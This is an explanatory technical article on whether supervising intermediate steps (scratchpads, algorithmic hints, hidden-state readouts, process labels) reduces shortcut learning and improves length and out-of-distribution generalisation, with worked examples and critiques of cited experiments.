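# Does supervising intermediate steps make neural networks rely less on shortcuts and generalise better?

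## What supervising intermediate steps means, and what a shortcut is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers train it by feeding it example inputs, measuring how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and changing the weights to reduce this error, called the loss. Many tasks have intermediate results, such as the carries in a long addition, the half-sorted list in a sort, or the lines of a worked solution in algebra. Researchers can score the network on the answer alone, which leaves open how it gets there, or on the intermediate results as well.

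Many researchers expect that scoring a network's intermediate steps will make it less likely to learn rules that work only on its training data, and so help it handle longer, noisier or otherwise unfamiliar inputs. Others attribute such gains to the network's architecture, or to the extra computation that writing out steps allows. Still others find that training on steps can itself teach a network faulty rules.

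### The training loss

Outcome supervision is training that scores only the final answer. If $y$ is the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ the network's output, the loss on one example is $L_{\text{answer}}(\hat{y}, y)$. Step supervision adds a term for each of $T$ intermediate results:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{step}}(\hat{s}_t, s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is a step label, the correct value of the $t$-th intermediate result, and $\hat{s}_t$ is the network's prediction of it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the steps count relative to the answer, and setting $\lambda = 0$ recovers outcome supervision. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (Li, Zia and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general version, in which every step has its own weight and its loss can attach to a different layer. Language model researchers usually call the two regimes "outcome-based"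 and "process-based", as Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) do in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.

### Five forms of step supervision

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they can write their steps out. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to do this in a stretch of text they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training text records that 9 + 7 leaves 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 leaves 8 and carries 0, and then gives the answer, 86. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. At test time, it has to continue from whatever it wrote itself. Because the steps and answer form one string of text, the two terms of the formula merge into a single sum over tokens, in which a long series of steps can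 outweigh a two-digit answer.

For classical algorithms such as sorting or finding shortest paths, a program can run the algorithm and record its state after every step. Veličković, Badia and colleagues (2022) call these records hints in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* and supply them for 30 textbook algorithms. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) gives the example of bubble sort, where a hint holds the current order of the list and the two elements last compared. The network updates an internal vector at each step, and a decoder must predict the hint from that vector. Teacher forcing, which replaces the predicted hint with the correct one during training, is optional. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) describes a set-up that applies it with a chosen probability.

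Researchers can supervise a network's intermediate steps without making it output them, by adding a loss on its hidden states, the vectors of activations that it computes at each layer and position. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, did this for the column totals in long multiplication. In 12 × 34, for instance, the tens column collects 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. They trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to output only the product. During training, they attached a small linear readout inside it and penalised the squared difference between the readout and the correct column total.

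With images, the intermediate results are often things a specialist would name. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) had networks predict findings such as bone spurs from a scan and then grade arthritis from those predictions alone.

Finally, people can judge steps that a model has already written. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution to a school maths problem. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. They trained a second model, called a process reward model, to predict these labels, then used its scores on new solutions either to pick the best of 96 attempts or to further train the model that wrote them. The formula above fits this form only loosely, because each label judges a step rather than giving its correct value.

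Only some of these forms change how much a network computes. A model that writes out its working does more computation before it answers. A readout on hidden states can be removed after training, so the model then does the same amount of computation per answer as one without it. Nye and colleagues list the added computation as one reason a scratchpad might help. A gain from written steps may therefore come partly from the labels and partly from the extra computation, and a simple comparison with answer-only training cannot show how much each contributes.

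### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small fully connected network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, stars appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and category. It had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape.

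A rule about shape and a rule about position fit the training set equally well. (Counting white pixels works too, because the moons are smaller.) More pictures of the same kind cannot distinguish the rules, because the rules give the same answer on all of them. Three of the same researchers argue in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* that nothing in the training set-up gives a reason to expect the network to rely on shape, however obvious shape seems to a person. Only shifted data, in which position and shape give different answers, can reveal which rule the network has learned.

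The link between position and category is a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link between a feature and the answer that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on such a link, so it fits the training data but fails when the link breaks. A network trained on data full of spurious correlations does not necessarily learn shortcuts. Whether it does depends largely on how often the link fails in the training data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) measures this as the share of training examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong answer. That share is zero in the stars and moons example. Real photographs of cows include a few on beaches, and a network can learn from these not to rely on the background.

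Shortcuts also occur outside toy data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

How could a step label help? Li and colleagues give a small worked case. Take the two-layer network $y = \sigma(w_2\,\sigma(w_1 x + b_1) + b_2)$, where $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero, and let the true weights $(w_1, w_2, b_1, b_2)$ be $(3, 1, -2, -7)$. For the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 the answer is 0 each time. The weights $(1, 3, -1, -10)$ also give 0 each time, so a loss on answers cannot separate the two, yet at $x = 4$ the true network gives 3 and its rival still gives 0. The inner values $\sigma(w_1 x + b_1)$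 already differ on the training inputs: 1, 4 and 7 for the true network, 0, 1 and 2 for the rival. Scoring the network on these values eliminates the rival. (The paper prints inner values of 0, 0 and 1, which fit neither set of weights; the values here follow from its formula.)

But other wrong solutions still fit the step labels. For example, the weights $(3, 1, -2, -8)$ reproduce every step label and every answer in the training set, but give 2 instead of 3 at $x = 4$. Even exact step labels narrow the set of rules that fit the data but don't necessarily leave only the right one. The network's architecture can also narrow this set. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in an image.

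### Four ways in which test data can differ

Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. OOD covers very different situations, and a network can cope with one and fail in another.

Length generalisation means succeeding on test problems longer than any in training, and problems can be longer in more than one way. *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) trained transformers on virtual sheets of paper, 4 or 6 cells wide with up to four folds, and asked which cells a punch through the folded stack would pierce. Answers were scored by exact match, so every part had to be correct. A standard transformer without step labels solved 97% of problems like those in training. It solved 17.1% of problems with sheets 8 cells wide, 2.1% with five to eight folds, and 0.4% with both changes.

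A second kind of test uses new combinations of familiar parts, as when a network trained on red circles and blue squares is shown a blue circle. A third kind changes the cues, so that a feature that used to predict the answer no longer does, as with the relocated stars or a cow on a beach. In a fourth kind, noise appears either in the input, such as blurred pixels or an irrelevant sentence in a word problem, or in the model's own working, such as a wrong digit three lines back.

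The most direct test for a shortcut is to change the cue it may rely on, because this breaks the link between that cue and the answer while leaving the rest of the problem the same. Failure on longer problems is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned a rule that happens to work on short inputs, or it may follow the right procedure but make a mistake in one of the many steps.

### From hints to scratchpads

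The idea is older than today's language models. Li and colleagues trace it to Yaser Abu-Mostafa's proposal to train neural networks with "hints", pieces of prior knowledge about the task that constrain the weights or generate more training data. Gülçehre and Bengio ran an early direct test of step labels in *Knowledge Matters* (2016, first submitted in 2013). Each image contained three small block shapes, and the network had to decide whether all three were the same, regardless of size and rotation. Support vector machines, decision trees and most of the neural networks they tried did little better than chance.

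They then built a network in two parts. The lower part examined one patch of the image at a time, and the upper part combined the results. When they first trained the lower part to name the shape in each patch, the test error with 40,000 training images was 3.1%, compared with 36.0% for a network with the same pattern of connections trained without these hints. With 80,000 images, the errors were 0.01% and 12.4%, though a larger network without hints reached 6.7%.

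Gülçehre and Bengio attributed the gap to optimisation rather than shortcuts, arguing that without guidance, training gets stuck even though a good solution exists. Their tables only partly support this, because the network without hints fitted its training images perfectly and failed on new ones, which looks more like memorising. Their better evidence is a run on more than a million fresh images, after which the network still got 27.5% of test images wrong. In all these experiments, the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the results show a large in-distribution gain but not whether hints help out of distribution.

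In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a recurrent network, one that processes its input step by step while carrying a memory forward, on execution traces, which are complete records of the subprograms a sorting or addition routine calls at each step. After training on 1,216 example traces for lists of 2 to 20 numbers, the network could sort lists of up to about 60. A standard recurrent network trained on the same number of examples, but given only the answers, failed on lists longer than 25. The traces may not explain the whole difference, because the trace-trained network also had movable pointers, a scratch pad and a memory of subprograms that the standard network lacked.

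Reed and de Freitas's addition experiment shows how much such things matter. Their network, trained on traces of problems with up to 20 digits, added 3,000-digit numbers without error. A network trained only on answers managed just over 2,000 digits once the researchers had lined up the digits and reversed their order, though it had twice as many training examples. Reed and de Freitas credited locality, since each operation needs only the few digits under the pointers.

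Nye and colleagues applied the approach to pre-trained language models without changing the architecture. They fine-tuned transformers to add numbers of one to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models trained on answers alone failed completely at the longer sums, while models with a scratchpad improved steadily as model size increased. The result reversed when the researchers trained models on only 374 tasks to predict the output of real Python programs. The model that wrote out the execution trace got 5% right, while the one that answered directly got 10%. With so few examples, learning to produce long traces seems to have hurt accuracy more than it helped.

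### The claim under examination

By 2022 the expectation was close to common opinion among people who train networks on algorithms. Veličković and colleagues wrote, almost in passing, that recorded trajectories are "typically crucial for OOD generalisation". To make that testable, take two networks with the same architecture and the same training inputs, and train one with $\lambda = 0$ and the other with $\lambda > 0$. The claim is that the network with step labels

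1. relies less on shortcuts, so that its answers change less when a spurious correlation breaks;
2. forms more structured internal representations, in which the intermediate results of the task are present in a usable form;
3. scores better on OOD data.

Each of these can hold without the others, although advocates usually treat the first two as the reasons for the third. A network may handle longer problems better only because it writes more and so computes more. It may also have the right intermediate values in its hidden states without using them to produce its answer. And a network can generalise better without being correct at every length. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), models learned to judge whether a statement holds for every item in a sequence, some from answers alone and some from the running truth value after each item.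 The models trained on the running value worked on longer sequences than the others, but they still failed past a certain length.

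## How robustness to longer and noisier inputs is measured

To test this claim, researchers need two networks that differ only in their step labels, and test data that go beyond the training data in a known way. Both are hard to arrange, since many comparisons change something else along with the labels, and a problem can be "longer" in several senses. A single score also may not show where the errors are.

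### Length, steps, state and new combinations

A long input does not always need many sequential steps. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a tiny convolutional network to add 16-bit binary numbers by applying one local rule at every position repeatedly until nothing changes. On random million-bit numbers, the network finished after 22 rounds because carries in random numbers rarely travel far. Adding 1 to a string of a million ones took 1,000,001 rounds because the carry has to pass through every position. A test set of long random sums therefore contains hardly any long chains of dependent steps.

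Tests can also enlarge the state, which is the information a solver must keep from one step to the next. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, had networks add a list of numbers modulo $m$, so that the running total can take $m$ values. They independently varied $m$ from 2 to 100 and the maximum list length from 5 to 30. In Gokul and Meher's paper-folding task, the state grows with the size of the sheet, and each extra fold adds to the number of steps.

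Models can fail on new combinations of familiar operations even when nothing gets longer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models on two operations on short strings, replacing each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet and moving the first letter to the end. After training on three of the four ordered pairs of operations, the models got the whole written solution right for the fourth pair 0.01% of the time. Another experiment kept the operations fixed and changed only the length of the string. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

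Some models periodically summarise their working and continue from the summary. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the total length of the reasoning on Sudoku puzzles varied by orders of magnitude, but each segment stayed about as long as in training. The paper treats this as a different and much easier problem than length generalisation, because the model never has to handle a longer context.

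### Three places where noise can enter

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a word problem does not change the correct answer, which is why distractor benchmarks use such sentences. Random damage to the input can change the answer, so its effects are harder to interpret. When Gokul and Meher replaced 10% of the tokens in their folding programs, exact match fell from 0.975 to 0.562 without state supervision and from 0.980 to 0.575 with it. They call this a null result, but a replaced token can turn one fold into another, and then even a perfect solver would miss the original answer. Zhao and colleagues found that inserting a token did more harm than deleting or replacing one, and that damage to the letters or the operations did the most harm.

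The training data can also contain wrong steps. When Gokul and Meher corrupted a quarter of their state labels, accuracy on out-of-distribution problems fell from 9.9% to 8.6%. A network trained without state labels scored 9.5%. Differences this small are weak evidence of a real effect because each condition had only one training run.

The third source of noise is the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Accuracy fell over successive turns, which could have been caused by the growing context or by the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The largest models were still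 nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they did worse the more errors it contained. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering did not lose accuracy, even when every earlier total was wrong.

### What the scores count

Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of steps in which the model updates its state correctly, even if the state it started from was wrong. Their stricter measure, task accuracy, is the share of runs with no mistakes up to a given step. Final-answer accuracy measures only whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the steps.

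Accuracy on the intermediate step and accuracy on the final answer can give opposite results. When Zhao and colleagues tested the unseen pair "rotate the string, then rotate it again", the models got the intermediate string right 100% of the time and the answer right 0.01% of the time. In training, a first-step rotation had always been followed by a letter shift, so the models probably applied a shift here too. Other models, trained only on "shift, then rotate" and tested on "rotate, then shift", scored 0% on the intermediate string and 100% on the answer. The order of these two operations does not affect the result, so models that repeated the trained order still got the right answer.

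Exact match is a severe measure for long outputs because a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found that over 90% of the errors in 100-digit addition were single-digit mistakes, after excluding two runs that failed almost entirely. An answer with one wrong digit still scores about 99% on per-digit accuracy. A large drop in exact match with little drop in per-digit accuracy therefore suggests occasional slips, while a large drop in both suggests that the procedure has broken down.

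Step measurements also depend on whether the model sees correct earlier steps or its own. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each step from correct earlier text, so an early mistake cannot affect later steps. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove that when a model runs on its own output, its expected loss on the final answer is at most a constant times the sum of its teacher-forced step losses. The constant does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum generally grows as steps are added.

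### The arithmetic of accumulating errors

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and that one error ruins the result. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step this gives

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90, \qquad 0.99^{50} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the length at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$, which is $H_s \approx \ln s / \ln p$. For $s = 0.5$, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. If step labels raise accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5%, the score on 100-step problems rises from 37% to 61%, although the networks trained with and without those labels may have learned the same rule.

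Real models often do worse than the formula predicts. On the symbolic Atom-Task of Liang and colleagues, a model trained on single steps solved 91.8% of three-step problems. The formula would then predict 77% at nine steps, but the model solved only 22%. One possible cause is the effect Sinha and colleagues found, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely.

Errors can also cluster on a few hard steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave language models the optimal strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, and had them carry it out one move at a time. Most moves had error rates near zero, but on larger puzzles a few went wrong more than half the time. Mean accuracy per move hides these failures. If 194 moves are perfect and one fails 60% of the time, mean accuracy is 99.7% and the formula predicts 55% success, but the true figure is 40%. The standard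 remedy is voting, where the model attempts each move several times and the most common result is used, but this doesn't help on hard moves because the most common result is wrong. With 12 pieces a side, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 16% of the time with voting, and 56% when it also planned several moves ahead wherever its attempts disagreed.

In other cases the formula is too pessimistic. Language models often notice and correct their own mistakes, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out. The paper also argues that only some tokens carry much risk, and gives a formula with two error rates:

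$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are "key". With 5 key tokens out of 100, an error rate of 1% on those and 0.01% on the rest, the output is right 94% of the time. Two rates alone do not remove the decay, though, since a uniform rate with the same average gives almost the same result. The formula makes a real difference only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the output.

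Errors can also cancel. In parity, the task of judging whether a string contains an odd number of ones, two wrong updates restore the correct running value. With an error rate $e$ per step, the final answer after $n$ steps is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + (1-2e)^n)$. At $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the final answer is right 57% of the time, though only 37% of runs have no errors. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so 57% is only slightly better than chance.

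### What else can produce the gain

Written steps add computation as well as labels, so the usual control replaces them with meaningless filler of the same length. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used strings of dots, ranging from no dots to the length of the longest chain of thought sampled for the question. Filler sometimes helps. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found gains on problems whose parts a model can work out in parallel, given suitable training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found gains across several tasks and models, but they levelled off and then shrank as the filler got longer.

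However, adding text does not generally improve accuracy by itself. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled many solutions from each of 25 models and paired short solutions with long ones that followed the same plan. For most models trained to reason, the longer solutions were no more accurate. In a separate experiment, they rewrote solutions at greater length and masked the numbers. The longer versions raised accuracy, while filler of equal length produced none of that gain.

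Another control keeps the labels but changes how the model can use them. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained transformers on the same partial sums in two formats. In the first, the model wrote out the sums after reading the input and could look back at them. In the second, it produced each sum as it read the corresponding number and could not look back at earlier sums. For lists of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, transformers needed 1,700 training examples with the first format and about 2 million with the second. Transformers trained only on final answers failed on all but the smallest cases. So the labels helped even without the extra computation, but far less than with it. Recurrent networks did better with the second format, so the result depends on the architecture. The experiment also tested in-distribution learning, not longer problems.

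Positional encoding is an easily overlooked confound. Designers usually give a transformer an added signal for each token's position, although a transformer that attends only to earlier tokens can learn positions without one. Absolute encodings give every position its own vector, so the network never learns to use the vectors for positions beyond the training length. Relative encodings represent the distance between tokens. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with four different treatments of position on sums of up to 40 digits, using the same answer format throughout. The best runs with a learned relative encoding called FIRE were nearly perfect at 100 digits, while the others got visibly worse beyond 60. A fair test of step labels has to use the same encoding in the networks trained with and without them, and preferably repeat the comparison with another encoding.

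Stopping training at a different point can reverse a study's conclusion. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) follows a 14-billion-parameter model trained on worked maths solutions. Its score on a coding benchmark was 37.5 before this training, 15.5 after 20 steps and 48.2 after 160. Anyone who stopped at step 20 would have concluded that the training made the model much worse at coding. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the checkpoint, or saved state of the network, using in-distribution data and a rule fixed in advance. That would have worked here, because the maths score also dipped at step 20, but it does not always work. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), in-distribution accuracy on addition stayed steady during training while accuracy on longer problems swung widely, so results from several checkpoints are more informative than results from one.

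The balance of classes can shift with input length. If a network must say whether every item in a list has some property, and each item has it with probability one half, the answer is yes for a quarter of two-item lists but for only 1 in 1,024 ten-item lists. A network that always answers no would appear to improve as the lists grow. Researchers can avoid this by balancing the answers at each length or by averaging the separate accuracies for yes and no.

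The outcome also depends on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the order of the training data. *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (2018) compared 50 seeds. All scored above 99% on standard test data, but on longer inputs the standard deviation of their scores was over 20 percentage points. Seeds that did well on longer inputs tended to do badly on inputs with repeated symbols (correlation −0.71). *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that on longer additions, runs mostly either succeed or fail, so few networks score near the mean. Reporting the share of runs that succeed and how well those runs do is therefore better than reporting the mean.

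Reporting only the best run can make a method look more reliable than it is. Zhou and colleagues state that they plot the best of ten runs. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time, while three runs will all fail about half the time. Comparing one method's best run with another's average can show a gain even when the methods are equally good.

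### Why a failure need not mean a shortcut

A model that has learned an exact rule can still score below 100%, although Wei argues that any such score proves it has learned a statistical pattern instead. A network that applies the right procedure with a 1% chance of a slip at each step fails 63% of 100-step problems, and the single-digit errors in long sums look much more like slips than the result of a wrong rule. Failure can also have a trivial cause. In Gokul and Meher's folding task, one input token gives the size of the sheet. The token for size 8 never occurred in training, so the network had no learned representation of it, and accuracy on size-8 sheets was low under every condition.

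Researchers can test for a shortcut better by breaking the link between a cue and the answer, as with the relocated stars, but they first need to know the cue. They can plant one, for example by making the answer even in every training problem that mentions a train, and then remove the pattern from the test problems.

Counterfactual inputs test a model on single examples. Researchers change the cue and keep everything that determines the answer fixed, or do the reverse, and check whether the output changes only when the answer does. Sinha and colleagues apply this logic in their edited histories, where they vary only the earlier mistakes and keep the next word and the arithmetic it requires the same.

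The usual measure for naturally occurring cues is worst-group accuracy. Researchers divide the test set into groups by answer and cue, such as cows on grass and cows on beaches, and report the lowest accuracy of any group. If 95% of the cow pictures show grass and the rest show beaches, a network that gets 99% of the grass pictures and 40% of the beach pictures right has an average accuracy of 96% and a worst-group accuracy of 40%.

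### A worked case: ORION

Gokul and Meher propose ORION, a method that supervises hidden states. After each operation, small extra outputs predict the true state from a hidden state, for instance how many layers of paper lie at each point of the folded sheet. The researchers trained transformers in four conditions, with or without this supervision and with either absolute or rotary positions. Rotary positions (RoPE) rotate the vectors used in attention so that the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The tasks were the folding task and GridShift, in which the rows and columns of a grid of labels slide round. Training covered one to four operations, and the depth tests used five to eight.

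| Positions | State supervision | Folding, more folds | Folding, larger sheet | GridShift, more shifts | GridShift, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No | 0.021 | 0.171 | 0.093 | 0.314 |
| Absolute | Yes | 0.026 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.306 |
| Rotary | No | 0.651 | 0.191 | 0.575 | 0.309 |
| Rotary | Yes | 0.667 | 0.196 | 0.598 | 0.308 |

Rotary positions alone raise exact match by 0.630 on unseen numbers of folds. Supervision raises it by 0.005 with absolute positions and by 0.016 with rotary positions. In GridShift, supervision lowers the score by 0.030 with absolute positions and raises it by 0.023 with rotary positions. No condition improves results much on larger sheets or grids.

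The 59.8% and 66.7% reported in the abstract are both depth scores of the combined model, the first from GridShift and the second from folding. Rotary positions produced nearly all of the gain in each. The abstract instead presents the 59.8% as length extrapolation recovered by rotary positions, and the 66.7% as depth extrapolation recovered by ORION.

According to the abstract, negative controls also show that the gain depends on labels that match the true state exactly. Four controls kept the extra outputs but trained them on random, shuffled, partly corrupted or scrambled targets, and a fifth dropped the extra loss and trained for longer. On problems with both more operations and a larger state, the controls scored 0.001 to 0.005 in folding and 0.034 to 0.052 in GridShift, against 0.022 and 0.225 for the full model. But all five controls used absolute positions, while the full model used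 rotary ones. The baseline with absolute positions scored 0.004 and 0.045, much like the controls, and a model with rotary positions but no intermediate supervision scored 0.018 and 0.224, close to the full model. The comparison therefore again mostly measures the effect of positional encoding. According to an appendix to the same paper, the scrambled targets, which keep all the information about the state but rearrange it, do as well as ORION when the encoding is the same.

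Supervision made the final hidden state change less from one operation to the next. It moved about 0.45 units with supervision and at least 1.18 without it, whichever encoding the network used (one unit is the typical spread of hidden states on familiar problems). With absolute positions, this smaller movement brought almost no improvement in the answers.

It is unclear whether the small gain on top of rotary positions would hold across seeds. The difference in folding is statistically significant across 1,000 test problems ($p = 0.036$), but that test compares particular trained networks and does not show that retraining would give the same result. Gokul and Meher calculate that they needed five seeds rather than the three they used. They did use five in a separate experiment with shorter training, where supervision added nothing at 3.5 million parameters, 0.4 percentage points at 11 million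 and 8.2 points at 26 million, with a gain in every seed at the largest size. This is their best evidence for state supervision, but they trained no control with rotary positions, so the gain could have come from correct state labels or from having an additional training signal of any kind.

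## The view that step labels rule out shortcuts

Step labels did little for Gokul and Meher's transformers in most conditions, but there is a good argument that they should help. A shortcut predicts the answer without producing the right intermediate values, so a loss on those values penalises it. Many tasks repeat the same kind of step, so a network can learn one rule from all the steps. New problems, including longer ones, mostly recombine familiar steps, so a network that has learned the rule should solve them.

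Suppose a set of word problems describes passengers getting on and off a vehicle and asks whether the final number on board is even. In the training problems, the answer happens to be yes whenever the vehicle is a train and no whenever it is a bus. A network trained only on answers can learn to look for the word "train". If it must also give the number of passengers after every stop, the word doesn't help, because it is the same whether 12 people are on board or 31. The network has to add the passengers who get on and subtract those who get off. A problem with five stops gives it five examples of this rule, which applies at every stop, however long the problem is.

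This argument has a gap, because a network that counts correctly could still base its final answer on the word "train", which always gives the right answer on the training data. The step labels constrain the counts, but only the answer loss constrains how the network uses them. Systems in which a fixed program computes the answer from the intermediate values don't have this gap, so the argument is strongest for them.

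### Four sums and three ways to read them

In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network reads concepts from the input, such as the digits in a picture, and fixed logical rules derive the answer from them. Researchers usually train the network on answers alone. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading the concepts that fits the training answers as well as any other but differs from the true one. In its driving example, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that reads pedestrians as red lights stops correctly every time. If that network guides an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance can drive into pedestrians.

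Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, use a case small enough to solve by hand. Each input shows two handwritten digits between 0 and 4, and the label is their sum. The training set contains only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Let $r_d$ be the number the network reads when it sees the digit $d$. To get every training answer right, it needs

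$$r_0 + r_0 = 0, \qquad r_0 + r_1 = 1, \qquad r_2 + r_3 = 5, \qquad r_2 + r_4 = 6.$$

The first two equations give $r_0 = 0$ and $r_1 = 1$. The other two contain three unknowns, so they only give $r_3 = 5 - r_2$ and $r_4 = 6 - r_2$. Since every reading must lie between 0 and 4, $r_2$ can be 2, 3 or 4.

| Reading of 2, 3 and 4 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 (correct) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
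| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three readings fit the training sums perfectly, but two of them are shortcuts. Ignoring order, these digits form eleven other pairs, and both shortcuts give the wrong sum for all of them except 1 + 1. Trained networks show much the same pattern. Marconato and colleagues trained three neuro-symbolic systems on this task, and accuracy was at least 90% on familiar sums but barely above zero on new ones. The networks read only about 43% of the digits correctly.

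Suppose the training data also label the digit 2, so that $r_2 = 2$. Then $r_3 = 5 - 2 = 3$ and $r_4 = 6 - 2 = 4$, so this one step label rules out both shortcuts and leaves only the correct reading, even though nobody labelled 3 or 4. This is the best case for step supervision, because the network now has to get 3 + 4 right without having seen that sum.

A label on 3 or 4 would have worked equally well, but labels on 0 and 1 would not have helped, because the sums already fix those readings. It therefore matters which steps are labelled. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a puzzle about coloured shapes, starting from a network that had learned a shortcut. Concept accuracy rose above 90% with 50 labels on the objects about which a varied set of networks was most uncertain, but levelled off at around 75% when the objects were chosen at random.

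More varied answers can rule out shortcuts, as step labels do. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds further sums to the four above, starting with 0 + 2 = 2. Since $r_0$ is already 0, that sum gives $r_2 = 2$ and determines the remaining values. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) points out that the ambiguity disappears when the training set contains every pair of digits. The sum 2 + 2 = 4 is enough to determine how the network reads 2, provided it reads both digits in the same way. Step labels are thus one way to add missing constraints, and they matter most when the answers fit several rules and nobody can collect the examples that would distinguish them.

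### When one label is not enough

The digit example is unusually favourable because each equation links two readings, so one label settles several others. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a case without such links, where the input is three bits and the answer is their parity. Suppose the network sees all three bits together and may map each input to any of the eight possible three-bit readings. Four of these readings have even parity and four have odd parity, so four readings give the right answer for each input. There are therefore $4^8 = 65{,}536$ ways to read the full set of eight inputs that give the right answer every time, and only one gets all the bits right.

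For the general case, let $S_y$ be the set of concept combinations that lead to answer $y$, and let $\nu_y$ be the number of those combinations that carry labels. The number of readings that fit both the answers and the labels is

$$\prod_{y} |S_y|^{\,|S_y| - \nu_y}.$$

In the parity task, each labelled combination divides the number of possible readings by four, so seven labels still leave four readings and it takes all eight to leave one. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of concept combinations, which doubles with every extra bit.

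Reusing one rule changes this. If a single reader handles each bit separately, it can only copy the bit, invert it, always output 0 or always output 1. Inverting three bits reverses the parity and the two constant outputs ignore the input, so only copying fits the answers, and no step labels are needed. Marconato and colleagues tested separate reading on parity and on the addition of all pairs of digits, collecting 30 runs per system that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Every parity run and between 83% and 100% of the addition runs had learned a shortcut when the network read the whole input at once, but none had when it read each part separately. This supports the premise that reusing a rule helps prevent shortcuts, but the reuse came from the architecture, and the networks had no step labels.

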